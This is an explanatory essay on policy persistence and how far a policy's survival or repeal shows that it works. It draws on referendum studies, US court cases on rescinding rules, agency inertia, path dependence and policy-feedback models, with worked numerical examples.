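A policy's survival should be more convincing evidence that it works when an opponent keeps it. Courts can give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who made it, because people seldom invent such things. Similarly, a party that opposed a policy and keeps it after taking office gives up a chance to please its supporters, and it might do so because the policy has had good results.

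In the model, a rival government's hostility makes a policy's survival informative only if the rival reconsidered the policy. Suppose a hostile government would repeal 95 per cent of the ineffective policies it reconsiders and 85 per cent of the effective ones. If it reconsiders every policy, 5 per cent of ineffective policies survive, against 15 per cent of effective ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, so survival raises the probability that a policy works from 50 to 75 per cent. If it reconsiders only one policy in five, 81 per cent of ineffective policies survive, against 83 per cent of effective ones, and survival raises the probability only to 51 per cent.

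Australia's Higher Education Contribution Scheme meets that condition. Students pay part of the cost of their degrees through the tax system after they graduate, depending on their income. The conservative Coalition opposed the scheme at first but came to support it about five years later. After the Coalition won the 1996 election, John Howard's government chose to keep it. Compton and colleagues judge that the scheme helped universities to expand without compromising access, and they report that enrolments tripled.

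The Coalition's choice is still only moderate evidence that the scheme achieved its social aims. The scheme also raised money, and Compton and colleagues note that later changes to it often reflected the political appeal of budget savings. A finance minister could value that revenue even if the scheme had done nothing for access. The Coalition also seems to have dropped its objection before it took office, so it may not have been very hostile when it decided. Evidence of its reasons, such as a cabinet paper comparing enrolment figures with savings, would help show which result it valued.

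### Why partisan repeal is weak evidence of failure

A repeal shows that somebody reconsidered the policy, which survival does not, so it can be much better evidence of whether the policy worked. In the original example, an ordinary successor repeals 30 per cent of the effective policies it reconsiders and 70 per cent of the ineffective ones. A repeal therefore lowers the probability that the policy worked from 50 to 30 per cent, whether the government reconsiders one policy in five or all of them.

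The evidence is far weaker when the successor would have repealed the policy almost regardless of its results. The table compares the ordinary successor with the hostile one, starting from a 50 per cent probability that the policy works.

| Successor | Share of policies reconsidered | Probability the policy works if it survives | Probability the policy works if the successor repeals it |
|---|---|---|---|
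| Ordinary | 20% | 52% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Hostile | 20% | 51% | 47% |
| Hostile | 100% | 75% | 47% |

A repeal by the hostile government lowers the probability that the policy works by only three points, because that government also repeals most of the effective policies it considers. If it repealed effective and ineffective policies at the same rate, a repeal would not change the probability.

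The timing of a repeal can help show whether it was based on evidence about how the policy worked. A president who revokes a predecessor's orders on taking office, as Trump did in 2017, may be relying on evidence from before the election, but the new administration has had little time to collect its own.

Repeal can even be a sign that a policy worked, if the successor rejects its aim. Clinton, for example, revoked George H. W. Bush's order on union notices. A president who wanted stronger unions would have had more reason to revoke the order if the notices had been reducing union membership than if workers had ignored them.

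## Inattention, legal procedure and agency routine

Inattention, legal procedure and agency routine are three common sources of inertia. In the model of the successor's decision, inattention lowers *a*, the chance that the government reconsiders the policy, and legal procedure raises *c*, the repeal cost. Agency routine does both, because a programme that runs smoothly attracts little notice and takes work to dismantle.

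### Inattention

To overcome inattention, somebody in the new government has to notice the policy, make a case against it and win it a place on a crowded agenda. This takes much less effort than a lawsuit or a vote in Congress, but evidence from American referendums suggests that important policies often don't get this attention, even in the long run.

Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University, traced what became of more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Each vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. *Persistence in policy*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the abstract of his paper, and he summarised the results in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023).

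He chose close votes because comparing all winners with all losers would mix the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. Popular proposals are more likely to pass and probably also more likely to last. A proposal that got 50.4 per cent of the vote was hardly more popular than one that got 49.6 per cent, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed the two results. On average, narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike in popularity, cost and quality, and differ only in that the winners became law. If their later histories differ, passing the vote is the likely cause.

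Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They fit a trend line to the cases on each side of a cut-off and measure the jump, or discontinuity, between the two lines at that point. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* applies the same logic to elections for the US House of Representatives, treating the winner of a close race as nearly random. *Redistribution Through Tax Relief* (2020) applies it to local referendums on property tax.

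A hundred years after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed at a later attempt, mostly in the first few years or decades, and the gap was about 40 points both 20 and 100 years after the vote. About half of the winners in force after a century would therefore probably not have been in force if a few votes had gone the other way.

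Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or absent, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. Voters who narrowly approved a policy and voters who narrowly rejected one started with almost the same views. If current preferences decided which policies were in force, the two groups should have ended up with similar shares of these policies in force.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies built their own support over time. Such changes could have moved the two groups' preferences apart, if voters had seen that a policy worked or come to depend on it. The finding counts against both policy feedback and learning from results as the general explanation. Voters may still have learned from results, because rising support for policies that worked and falling support for those that didn't could have cancelled out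 in an average over hundreds of policies.

The explanation that best fits his data is that people stop thinking about the issue (declining salience). Proposals tend to reach the ballot when interest is unusually high, so interest usually drops back towards its ordinary level afterwards. If this explanation is right, policies that keep people's attention should persist less. Persistence was indeed modestly weaker when a policy directly affected many people and when newspapers had covered the subject before the election season.

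Freitas-Groff also checked whether the surviving policies were too trivial for anyone to repeal. He rated each policy's likely impact on a five-point scale and collected official predictions of its effect on public finances. Neither measure predicted how long policies lasted. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete widened the gap between winners and losers, since legislators often repeal such policies. The results were similar across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies.

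People may not complain about a policy even when they dislike it. In a chapter on institutions in Moran, Rein and Goodin's *The Oxford Handbook of Public Policy*, Ellen Immergut describes Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel districts in the 1950s. In East Chicago, complaints about dirty laundry grew into a movement that won pollution controls. In Gary, where US Steel had its headquarters, nobody complained. Crenson thought people there were more likely to have feared for their jobs than to have cared less about clean air. A government that heard no complaints from Gary would have learned little about whether its smoke policy was any good.

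Some ballot decisions don't last. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) applied the same method to local referendums on preserving land. Municipalities where a first proposal narrowly failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than those where one narrowly passed, and to approve about 0.28 more. Advocates often came back and won. This fits the early years in Freitas-Groff's data, when many losers caught up, but it also shows that inattention is a much weaker force where an organised group keeps returning to the subject. Opponents can be persistent too. In 2025 Missouri repealed a paid sick leave requirement that had come from a ballot measure (Kutner, 2025, *Mo. Paid Leave Rollback Shows Wage Ballot Measure Limits*). Employers were unlikely to forget the requirement because they had to keep paying for it.

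Freitas-Groff concedes that he has too few cases of any single kind of policy, such as pollution rules, to say whether it behaves differently from the rest. He counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, so he could have missed a looser substitute, although he thinks this rarely matters. Persistence seems weaker where politicians can bargain over the size of a measure. Failed tax proposals and bills in Congress often pass later in a weaker form. A single vote may also matter less for policies with wide support, because they would probably pass eventually. In a simulation for a later version of the paper, the effect of passing was about a quarter smaller after 100 years for proposals with more than 55 per cent support. He found similar patterns in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad, but those samples are smaller and cover shorter periods. The hundred-year figures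 rest on votes held before about 1923, since only those had a record that long when he published his results.

The study measured whether policies were in force but not what they achieved. According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS profile of his dissertation, the results imply that many policies are misaligned with social welfare. That is plausible. If two similar states differ on a policy only because of an old, nearly random vote, at least one probably has the wrong policy for its circumstances. But the data can't show whether one state kept a useless policy or the other never adopted a useful one.

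The 80 per cent figure does limit how much we can infer from a policy's age. Suppose half of the narrow winners work. Under the formula in the previous section, a policy still in force a century later has at most about a 63 per cent chance of working (0.5 divided by just under 0.8), even if none of the policies that disappeared worked.

### Legal procedure

A successor that has noticed a policy and wants to end it has to get past the veto points, which are the stages where somebody can stop a change. For a US statute, they include the committees in each chamber of Congress, the votes of both chambers and the president's signature. A repeal may be likely to pass each veto point but unlikely to pass them all. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of four veto points, and the chances are independent, it passes all four only 24 per cent of the time. The policy's supporters had to get past the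 same veto points to adopt it, but now the veto points protect it from its opponents.

A regulation has fewer veto points, but the agency has to go through public comment again to rescind it. Bowers and Sheffner explain that courts then examine the rescission as closely as they would a new rule. A regulation becomes much harder to undo on the day it appears in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Before that day, a new administration can generally withdraw it without public comment, and recent presidents have told agencies to do so soon after taking office. After publication, courts have usually treated even a suspension as a rule change that needs the full procedure.

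The leading case on rescission, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983, reproduced on FindLaw), concerned Standard 208, a federal rule on protecting people in car crashes. Regulators had issued about 60 notices on it since the 1960s. The 1967 version required seatbelts, but too few people wore them, so the government turned to passive restraints, airbags and automatic belts that work without any action by the passenger. In 1976 the transport secretary, William Coleman, found the technology feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it within months of taking office. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

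In 1981, after Ronald Reagan became president, NHTSA rescinded the requirement. The agency had expected carmakers to fit airbags in 60 per cent of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Instead, they planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent, most of them a type that drivers could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that a requirement costing about 1 billion dollars was not worth keeping.

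Insurance companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled that the rescission was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if NHTSA thought detachable belts were useless, it should have considered requiring airbags, an option it had not discussed. Five also thought that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. In Volkswagen Rabbits with such belts, 84 per cent of people wore them, compared with 34 per cent in Rabbits with ordinary belts. NHTSA had discounted this comparison because the Rabbits with automatic belts also had a device that stopped the car from starting while the belt was detached. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented on that part, added that those buyers had chosen the equipment themselves. He also thought that a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reassess a rule's costs and benefits.

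The decision did not oblige the government to keep the requirement permanently, because the Court accepted that an agency may revoke a rule when it is seriously uncertain whether the rule will work, if it explains the uncertainty and the evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the transport secretary adopted a new passive restraint requirement after the case and phased it in over four years from September 1986.

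A rule's survival in court is loosely related to whether it works. An agency must explain why it is rescinding a rule, and strong evidence that the rule saves lives makes a convincing explanation harder to write. But judges look for gaps in the agency's reasoning and do not decide for themselves whether the rule is a good one. A useless rule can therefore survive because the agency trying to rescind it was careless, and a useful one can still be rescinded if the agency is careful.

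Survival had even less to do with effectiveness in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA). The programme, which the Obama administration started in 2012, let certain immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children apply for two years' protection from deportation, with permission to work and access to some federal benefits. About 700,000 people had used it. In September 2017 the attorney general advised that the programme was unlawful, and the next day Elaine Duke, the acting homeland security secretary, decided to end it.

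The Court found two faults in Duke's decision. The legal objection applied to the benefits, but she had also ended the protection from deportation without considering whether to keep it. She had also failed to consider how far people relied on the programme. Nine months after the decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, offered further reasons, but the Court refused to weigh them because the department had not acted on them. The majority did not decide whether DACA was a good policy. The department could try again with a fuller explanation, as Ballotpedia noted at the time, but 33 months had passed since Duke's decision and only seven months of Trump's first term remained.

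DACA also shows that a policy can be harder to end than to start. The Obama administration created the programme with a memorandum, without the notice and comment that a regulation needs. By 2017 hundreds of thousands of people had arranged their lives around it, and the government had to take account of them in ending it. A related programme for parents would have covered up to 4.3 million people, but courts blocked it before it began. When the department rescinded the parents' programme in June 2017, it could point out that the programme had never taken effect.

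The two cases are famous because the government lost, so they don't show how often courts block a rescission. They still help in comparing how hard it is to repeal each of the four main kinds of American policy.

| Instrument | Who must agree to end it | Least the successor must do | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign a new order | Low cost, unless Congress has put the terms into a statute |
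| Guidance or memorandum | The agency | Withdraw the document, usually without public comment | Low cost, but a court may demand better reasons if many people rely on it |
| Regulation | The agency and White House reviewers | Propose, take comments, answer them and issue a final rule | Two to four months for comments and the final delay alone, then the risk of losing in court |
| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president, or enough votes to override a veto | Pass a new statute | Finding the votes |

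Congress can overturn a regulation without going through the usual procedure, but only if the regulation is recent. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, as the Congressional Research Service explains, both chambers can use a fast-track procedure to pass a resolution overturning a rule, and the rule ends if the president signs the resolution. Congress doesn't have to explain its evidence to a court, so this kind of repeal can leave even less of a record of whether the rule worked.

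Legal procedure slows repeal, but it can't be the main reason so many policies survive. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, yet about 85 per cent of orders last through a rival's term. Freitas-Groff found that persistence varied little between states where it is easy to put a proposal on the ballot and states where it is hard. Procedure seems to matter more for agencies, since those that Congress created by statute were less likely to end. But those agencies may also have had broader support from the start, which would make the law's effect look larger than it is.

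Issuing an executive order may also take more work than it appears to. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower discusses Andrew Rudalevige's archival research, which shows that orders often come out of long negotiations between the White House and several agencies. A president who wants to replace an order may have to negotiate again. Thrower notes that nobody has established whether revoking an order takes more or less negotiation than amending one.

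### Agency routine

Even a successor with the legal power to end a policy needs officials to carry out the decision. Suppose a new housing minister wants to end the lead-paint inspections. The ministry has 40 trained inspectors, a database of every landlord, a set of forms and a contract with a laboratory. The finance ministry bases each year's budget on the previous year's, so the money arrives unless someone asks for it to stop. If the minister does nothing, the inspections continue. To end them, the minister must find other work for the inspectors, cancel or pay off the contract, tell the landlords and decide what happens to unfinished cases.

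Closing a programme also costs money before it saves any. Suppose the inspections cost 5 million dollars a year, including 2 million for a laboratory contract that the ministry must pay for three more years even if the inspections stop. Closing the inspectorate would cost 4 million at once, mainly in redundancy pay. The ministry would then save 3 million a year and break even after 16 months. A minister who expects to hold the job for a year has no financial reason to close it, whether or not the inspections prevent any poisonings.

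DeLeon set out six reasons why government organisations and policies live so long. Applied to the lead-paint act, they are:

- intellectual reluctance: ministers and legislators dislike thinking about ending something, partly because it means admitting that it failed
- institutional permanence: the inspectorate's founders built it to last
- dynamic conservatism: the inspectorate adapts to stay alive, for instance by starting to test for mould when lead becomes rare
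- anti-termination coalitions: inspectors, laboratories and tenants' groups join forces to defend it
- legal obstacles: the ministry has to follow a set procedure before it can close anything
- high start-up costs: a government that ends the inspections has to pay to build something in their place.

Intellectual reluctance also helps to explain inattention. The legal obstacles are the veto points and procedures that protect statutes and regulations. Institutional permanence and dynamic conservatism come closest to what people usually mean by bureaucratic inertia. DeLeon proposed giving agencies an incentive to evaluate their own programmes and end any that proved deficient, which implies that he thought agencies usually lacked such an incentive.

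These obstacles helped prolong the life of the National Hansen's Disease Center, a US federal hospital for people with leprosy. *The evolution of research on organizational termination* reviews a 1992 study by Frantz, who asked why the centre had lasted so long without a basis in scientific knowledge. Using DeLeon's list, Frantz identified several causes, including the intellectual reluctance of Congress. The centre's long life did not mean that it was medically necessary.

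A case like this shows that the obstacles can keep an ineffective institution going, but not how often they do. Researchers have mostly tested DeLeon's ideas on single cases, many chosen because termination was difficult. APPAM's *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*, the outline of a conference panel, describes the theory as under-tested and points out that nobody has established which obstacles matter most.

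Routine can also preserve something different from the original policy. Immergut recounts Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that builds dams and once ran farming programmes in the American South. The agency signed agreements with local farmers' organisations to carry out these programmes, and large landowners had the most influence in those organisations. The demonstration programmes then mainly distributed phosphates, a fertiliser that required crop rotation and so was of little use to tenants with small plots. After landowners protested, the agency also sharply reduced the strips of land it set aside for conservation around its reservoirs. The agency survived, but its commitments to its partners had changed what it did and whom it helped.

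Defenders of long-lived policies can fairly reply that career officials stay when ministers change, and see the results at first hand. An inspector who has found lead in hundreds of nurseries may fight for the inspections because they protect children, and a new minister who defers to that inspector is relying on real knowledge. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *State Farm*, quoting an earlier decision that a settled course reflects the agency's "informed judgment" about how to carry out its task, which creates a presumption in favour of keeping it. Thrower attributes the longer life of orders made in conflict with Congress partly to their higher quality. Rudalevige has preliminary evidence that longer deliberation inside the government has a similar effect.

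The officials' support for a policy is stronger evidence that it works if they would be unlikely to defend one that didn't. Suppose a programme has a 50 per cent probability of working, and the officials would defend 90 per cent of effective programmes. Their support raises that probability to 75 per cent if they would defend 30 per cent of ineffective programmes, but to only 51 per cent if they would defend 85 per cent of them.

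To find out whether officials defend a programme because they have learned that it works, researchers could look at programmes that outsiders have already evaluated. If officials defend the failures as firmly as the successes, they are probably protecting their routine or their jobs. Researchers could also read what officials wrote to ministers. A memo that compares poisonings in inspected and uninspected flats is better evidence of learning than one about redundancies and wasted software. Former inspectors who now work elsewhere have less to lose, so their opinions would be useful too, especially if they differ from those of their old colleagues. It would also be a sign of learning if officials gave up the parts of a programme that had no effect while fighting for the rest.

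When NHTSA rescinded the requirement in Standard 208 in 1981, it still acknowledged that airbags could save lives, even though this made the rescission harder to justify. The Supreme Court later used the admission against it. A technical judgement that stays the same under secretaries who want opposite things is less likely to come from habit or loyalty, so it is better evidence that airbags work than how long the rule lasted.

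An interruption can also be informative, because a policy that has stopped can't return through inertia alone. *How do populist discourses influence policy termination?* (Policy & Politics, 2025) describes how Doug Ford's government in Ontario ended a school curriculum and later introduced a nearly identical one under another name. Someone had to decide to bring it back, but that decision may have had little to do with what pupils had learned. Most parents had supported the old curriculum, which gave the government a political reason to restore it, and officials could reuse the old text more cheaply than they could write a new one.

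## Path dependence and the support a policy creates for itself

Inattention, legal procedure and agency routine can keep a policy in place even if hardly anyone outside the government wants it. Other policies last because people and firms have arranged their affairs around them and would lose out if the policies ended. In the model of the successor's decision, this reliance raises the repeal cost *c* as the policy ages. It can also raise *v*, the policy's value to the new government, if the people who gain from the policy are voters or donors that government needs.

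### The Polya urn

A simple game shows how early chance can settle a later outcome. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Mathematicians call this a Polya urn. One game might begin like this:

| Draw | Colour drawn | Red balls now | Black balls now | Chance that the next ball is red |
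|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Red | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | Red | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | Black | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 4 | Red | 4 | 2 | 67% |

In the Polya urn, early draws change the odds of every later draw, because the player returns each ball along with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, red ends up in the majority in three out of four long games. Later draws matter far less. Once the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the next draw can only move the red share to 60.4 or 59.4 per cent. The red share settles down in every game, but at a different level each time, and nobody can predict that level at the start. If the player returned only the ball drawn, about half of a thousand draws would be red whatever the first few were.

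Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the urn to explain why political arrangements last. He defines path dependence as a process of increasing returns, in which each step along a path makes the next more likely because switching to an alternative becomes harder. He also concludes from the urn that the order of events is crucial. But Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, points out that order makes no difference in a Polya urn. Red followed by black leaves the same four balls as black followed by red, so the future odds are the same. Early draws have more influence because they affect more of the later ones. The urn therefore can't model a claim that order mattered, such as the claim that pensions had to come before health insurance.

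### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns in technology, and Pierson applies them to politics. For the lead-paint act, they might work as follows:

- **Set-up costs:** landlords strip old paint and buy testing equipment, and they don't have to pay for this again while the act continues.
- **Learning:** surveyors get faster at finding lead, so tests become cheaper.
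- **Coordination:** banks and insurers start asking for a lead certificate, so landlords want one even if no inspector calls.
- **Adaptive expectations:** builders expect the act to last and train lead specialists, which makes compliance easier and the act more likely to last.

Railways are a clear example of coordination. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, reports that new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect with, even when engineers preferred another. Owners of existing lines seldom convert them unless their neighbours do too.

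Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to path dependence. People who dislike a law can't switch to a competitor, as they could with a bad product, so they adapt to it. A party or pressure group is hard to start, and people prefer to join one they expect others to join. Winners can also use their power to change the rules in their favour.

A bad path is also harder to leave in politics than in business. An inefficient firm loses customers to its rivals, but few public agencies have rivals. Politicians face the drawbacks of a change immediately, while its benefits may arrive after they have left office. In 1981 David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, reportedly declined to spend political capital on the federal pension programme's long-term finances because they were "some other guy's problem". Lawmakers also often make laws hard to change, to protect them from future opponents.

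Pierson doubts that learning corrects many of these mistakes. The results of policies are hard to see, and people tend to absorb evidence that fits their existing beliefs and filter out the rest. If he is right, learning from results rarely explains why a policy survives.

Governments have one advantage over markets because they can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain's did when it moved the country to the metric system. Pierson regards this as a modest example, because the main difficulty was coordination and switching costs were fairly low.

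### How Social Security built its own support

Policy feedback is the effect a policy has on the interests, beliefs and capacities that shape later politics. The standard example is Social Security, the US federal pension programme, which Congress created in 1935.

Social Security's beneficiaries became a political force. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, discusses work by the political scientist Andrea Campbell, who showed that the programme helped to make older Americans the country's most politically active age group. Their pensions gave them money, free time and a reason to follow politics. In the 1980s and 1990s, politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Older people were the only age group to respond with a surge of letters to elected officials, and they helped to defeat the cuts.

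Social Security also changed the plans of people still working, who paid payroll taxes for decades and came to count on a pension. Their taxes funded current pensions, so a government that moved workers into private accounts would have had to find other money for those pensions. In a 1994 book, Pierson concluded that such commitments greatly limited what Reagan could do to the programme.

Policies can change the general public's beliefs too. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, surveys found that support for smoking bans rose after governments adopted them. People may have learned that the bans worked, or just got used to them.

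Feedback can also increase state capacity, the government's ability to run and develop a programme. Creating Social Security gave the government a staff of experts who wanted to expand it. Martha Derthick's 1979 history of the programme describes how these officials defended it during the Second World War, before it had many beneficiaries. After the war they influenced the agenda of the advisory councils that recommended changes to it, and they lobbied for new programmes, including Medicare.

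### Feedback that weakens a policy

Social Security nearly failed to build this support. The government began collecting its payroll tax in 1937, but the original act delayed pensions until 1942. A separate programme for poor older people was already paying benefits and becoming more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended coverage to surviving dependants. Supporters still feared for Social Security in the mid-1940s, and Congress strengthened it again in 1950. Its original design therefore can't fully explain its long life.

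Other programmes never gained a strong constituency. Model Cities, a federal programme of the 1960s, was supposed to test whether concentrated aid could help a dozen distressed cities. To win votes in Congress, its sponsors made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding. Nobody received enough to fight for the programme, and the government merged it into another one a few years later. Its end is weak evidence about whether concentrated aid works, because Congress had spread the aid too widely to test the idea.

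A policy can turn its intended beneficiaries against it. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 added prescription drug coverage to Medicare and charged richer pensioners up to 800 dollars extra to help pay for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would have to pay the full 800 dollars. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most. Congress repealed the act about a year later, before it had much time to produce results that anyone could judge.

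Support can also fall as a programme grows. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada have found that the public tends to want less spending after the government spends more, and more after it cuts back. They call this a thermostatic effect, and it works against increasing returns.

It isn't clear how often feedback protects policies, because researchers have tended to study cases where it appeared, as Campbell herself has pointed out. Freitas-Groff studied state policies chosen by how close the original vote was and found no evidence that they built their own support.

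### Coate and Morris's model

Economists often say that a policy persists because the people who gain from it form an interest group to defend it. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) consider this explanation incomplete. If farmers are organised well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have won it themselves, and so would have it today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it. To show that its introduction mattered, someone has to explain how it changed the farmers' incentives.

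Coate and Morris answer that beneficiaries make investments that pay off only if the policy continues. Their 1999 article models one firm over two periods. Suppose that each period is a year and the firm can either export its goods or sell them at home. Selling at home is more profitable only if a tariff keeps out foreign competitors. In the second year, the firm can offer the politician in charge a payment in return for a tariff. The politician cares about both the payment and national wealth.

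The following figures, in millions of dollars, are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions:

- The firm earns 10 a year from exports.
- It earns 16 a year at home with a tariff, and 4 without one.
- It pays 3 each time it switches markets.
- The tariff costs the public 14 a year if the firm sells at home.
- The politician will accept a payment that at least equals the loss of national wealth.

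Suppose first that the firm is still exporting when the second year begins. With a tariff, it could switch and earn 16 − 3 = 13 instead of 10, so it would pay up to 3 for the tariff. But national wealth would fall from 10 to 16 − 3 − 14 = −1, so the politician would require 11 to enact it. That is more than the firm would pay, so there is no tariff.

Now suppose the firm is already selling at home. If the tariff ended, the firm would switch back to exports and earn 10 − 3 = 7. With the tariff it earns 16, so it would pay up to 9 to keep it. National wealth would be 7 without the tariff and 16 − 14 = 2 with it, so the politician requires only 5, which the firm pays to keep the tariff.

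The first year's policy determines which of these situations arises. If there is a tariff in the first year, an exporter that switches earns 13 that year and 16 − 5 = 11 the next, for a total of 24. Exporting in both years would earn it 20, so it switches. Without a tariff in the first year, switching would earn it only 1 and then 11, so it keeps exporting.

| | Tariff in year 1 | No tariff in year 1 |
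|---|---|---|
| Firm's market | Home | Export |
| Most the firm would pay for a tariff in year 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Payment the politician requires | 5 | 11 |
| Tariff in year 2 | Yes | No |

In the second year, national wealth would be 5 million dollars higher without the tariff, even after the cost of switching back. The tariff persists even though removing it would benefit the country as a whole, at the firm's expense.

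The result depends on the switching cost. If switching were free, the firm would offer at most 6 for the tariff and the politician would require 8, whatever had happened in the first year. The model therefore predicts that policies persist more when their beneficiaries have invested more in them, and researchers could test this.

In the model, an interruption can also end a policy permanently. Suppose the firm starts out in the home market, and an international lender pays the government to go without the tariff for a year. The firm switches to exports and no longer finds it worthwhile to pay for the tariff's return. A politician who expects a tariff to persist might also reject it, even if having it for one year would benefit everyone.

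Coate and Morris make the strong assumptions that the public doesn't lobby and that voters don't respond to the tariff by choosing a politician who cares more about national wealth. If there were several firms, each might leave the others to pay for lobbying, and the tariff could end even though the firms would gain from keeping it.

### Firms that have already paid to comply

A similar process could lead firms to support a regulation they once opposed. Suppose a large landlord has to spend 10 million dollars stripping lead paint before its flats can pass the tests, and then 1 million a year on testing. The act also brings it 2 million a year in extra rent, because some competitors can't let their flats until they do the same work. Over five years, the landlord expects to pay 15 million and gain 10 million, so it lobbies against the act. Once it has stripped the paint, it expects to pay only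 5 million over the next five years and still gain 10 million, so it lobbies to keep the act.

The landlord would change sides even if removing the paint had no effect on poisoning. Its support is evidence that the act helps its business, but a minister learns little about children's health from hearing that landlords are satisfied.

A sunk cost doesn't create support by itself. If every competitor had also stripped its paint, and nobody new could enter the market, the landlord would no longer earn the extra rent. Repeal would still save the landlord 1 million dollars a year, so it would have a reason to oppose the act, though a weaker one than before it stripped its own paint. Some rules also impose recurring costs, such as the paid sick leave that Missouri employers had to keep funding. To test whether compliance has created support, researchers could check whether firms changed their lobbying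 after paying to comply, and whether firms with more vulnerable competitors changed the most.

Some of the act's effects would outlast it anyway, because the paint would stay off the walls. Lowande and Poznansky found the same outcome immutability behind some executive orders.

Adjustment costs can also be a good reason to keep a policy. *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation* (Zhao and Kling, 2000) shows that an authority that expects future transaction costs should often make a smaller change or none. A government that would have preferred tests every six years might sensibly keep a five-year cycle if landlords, laboratories and insurers had based their contracts on it.

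### Harmless and harmful path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that writers on path dependence often move too quickly from showing that an early choice had lasting effects to claiming that the result is inefficient. They distinguish three degrees:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. A country that drives on the left may be no worse off than one that drives on the right.
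- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third-degree:** people know that a feasible alternative would be better, even after the cost of switching, and still don't adopt it.

In their view, only third-degree path dependence is inefficient, because only then could someone have done better. Suppose a new lead test would save 10 million dollars over ten years. If switching to it costs 15 million, the government is right to keep the old test, even if everyone wishes it had started with the new one. If switching costs 4 million, keeping the old test wastes 6 million.

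The most famous disputed case is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY beat a better layout, designed by August Dvorak, because it had a head start. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines that typists could use. David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days. If so, QWERTY would be a third-degree case. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged this history in a 1990 paper. They also argue that markets tend to prevent such mistakes, because people who recognise a better product can profit by investing in it.

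Pierson replies that this argument applies poorly to politics. Nobody can patent a better pension system or raise venture capital to replace the existing one. In their dictionary entry *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their own conclusion to private markets and acknowledge that less is known about other settings. Pierson adds that path dependence can explain why a country has a particular policy even if nobody could have chosen better at the time.

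### What an analyst has to show

Critics often complain that path dependence redescribes stability without explaining it. If the only evidence that a policy is path dependent is that it has lasted, calling it path dependent doesn't explain why it lasted. Pierson, who shares some of this concern, criticises scholars who use the term to mean little more than "history matters", and he accepts that path dependence is hard to test with many variables and few cases.

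Page argues that even evidence of increasing returns is not enough to show path dependence, because either can exist without the other. He discusses Jacob Hacker's account of American health insurance, in which President Franklin Roosevelt won public pensions but not national health care. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped employers from raising pay but let them offer health benefits, which unions and workers later came to expect. Page thinks increasing returns explain only part of this history, because constraints such as the wage controls also pushed employers toward offering health benefits.

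An analyst who wants to explain a policy's survival by path dependence should therefore show four things:

1. The government could realistically have chosen something else at the start.
2. Something specific grew after the policy began, such as private investment, the membership of a pressure group or the number of trained officials.
3. The policy caused that growth. An interest group that was already powerful might have won the policy at any time.
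4. The growth affected the successor's decision. Cabinet papers that discuss landlords' investments would be good evidence, but a minister who had never heard of the act would point to inattention.

The best test of path dependence is whether a temporary event has a permanent effect. Meng (2016) used this idea to study American electricity generation in *Estimating Path Dependence in Energy Transitions*. If path dependence is strong, a temporary shock to the mix of fuels can start a lasting move from dirty fuels to clean ones, and he found evidence consistent with this over the twentieth century. The effect has to last, because history can also affect outcomes only for a while. One close vote might make a city adopt smoke controls 20 years after another city, but the two would have identical rules from then on.

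A path-dependent policy can still be effective. Pensioners defend a pension because it pays them, so their support is good evidence that the money arrives but weaker evidence that the programme reduces poverty at a reasonable cost. Durability can also help a policy work. Landlords, for example, are more likely to strip their paint if they expect the act to last. Patashnik and Zelizer similarly argue that when a law passes by a narrow margin, people may doubt that the government will stick to it, and so may not make the changes it needs to be effective.

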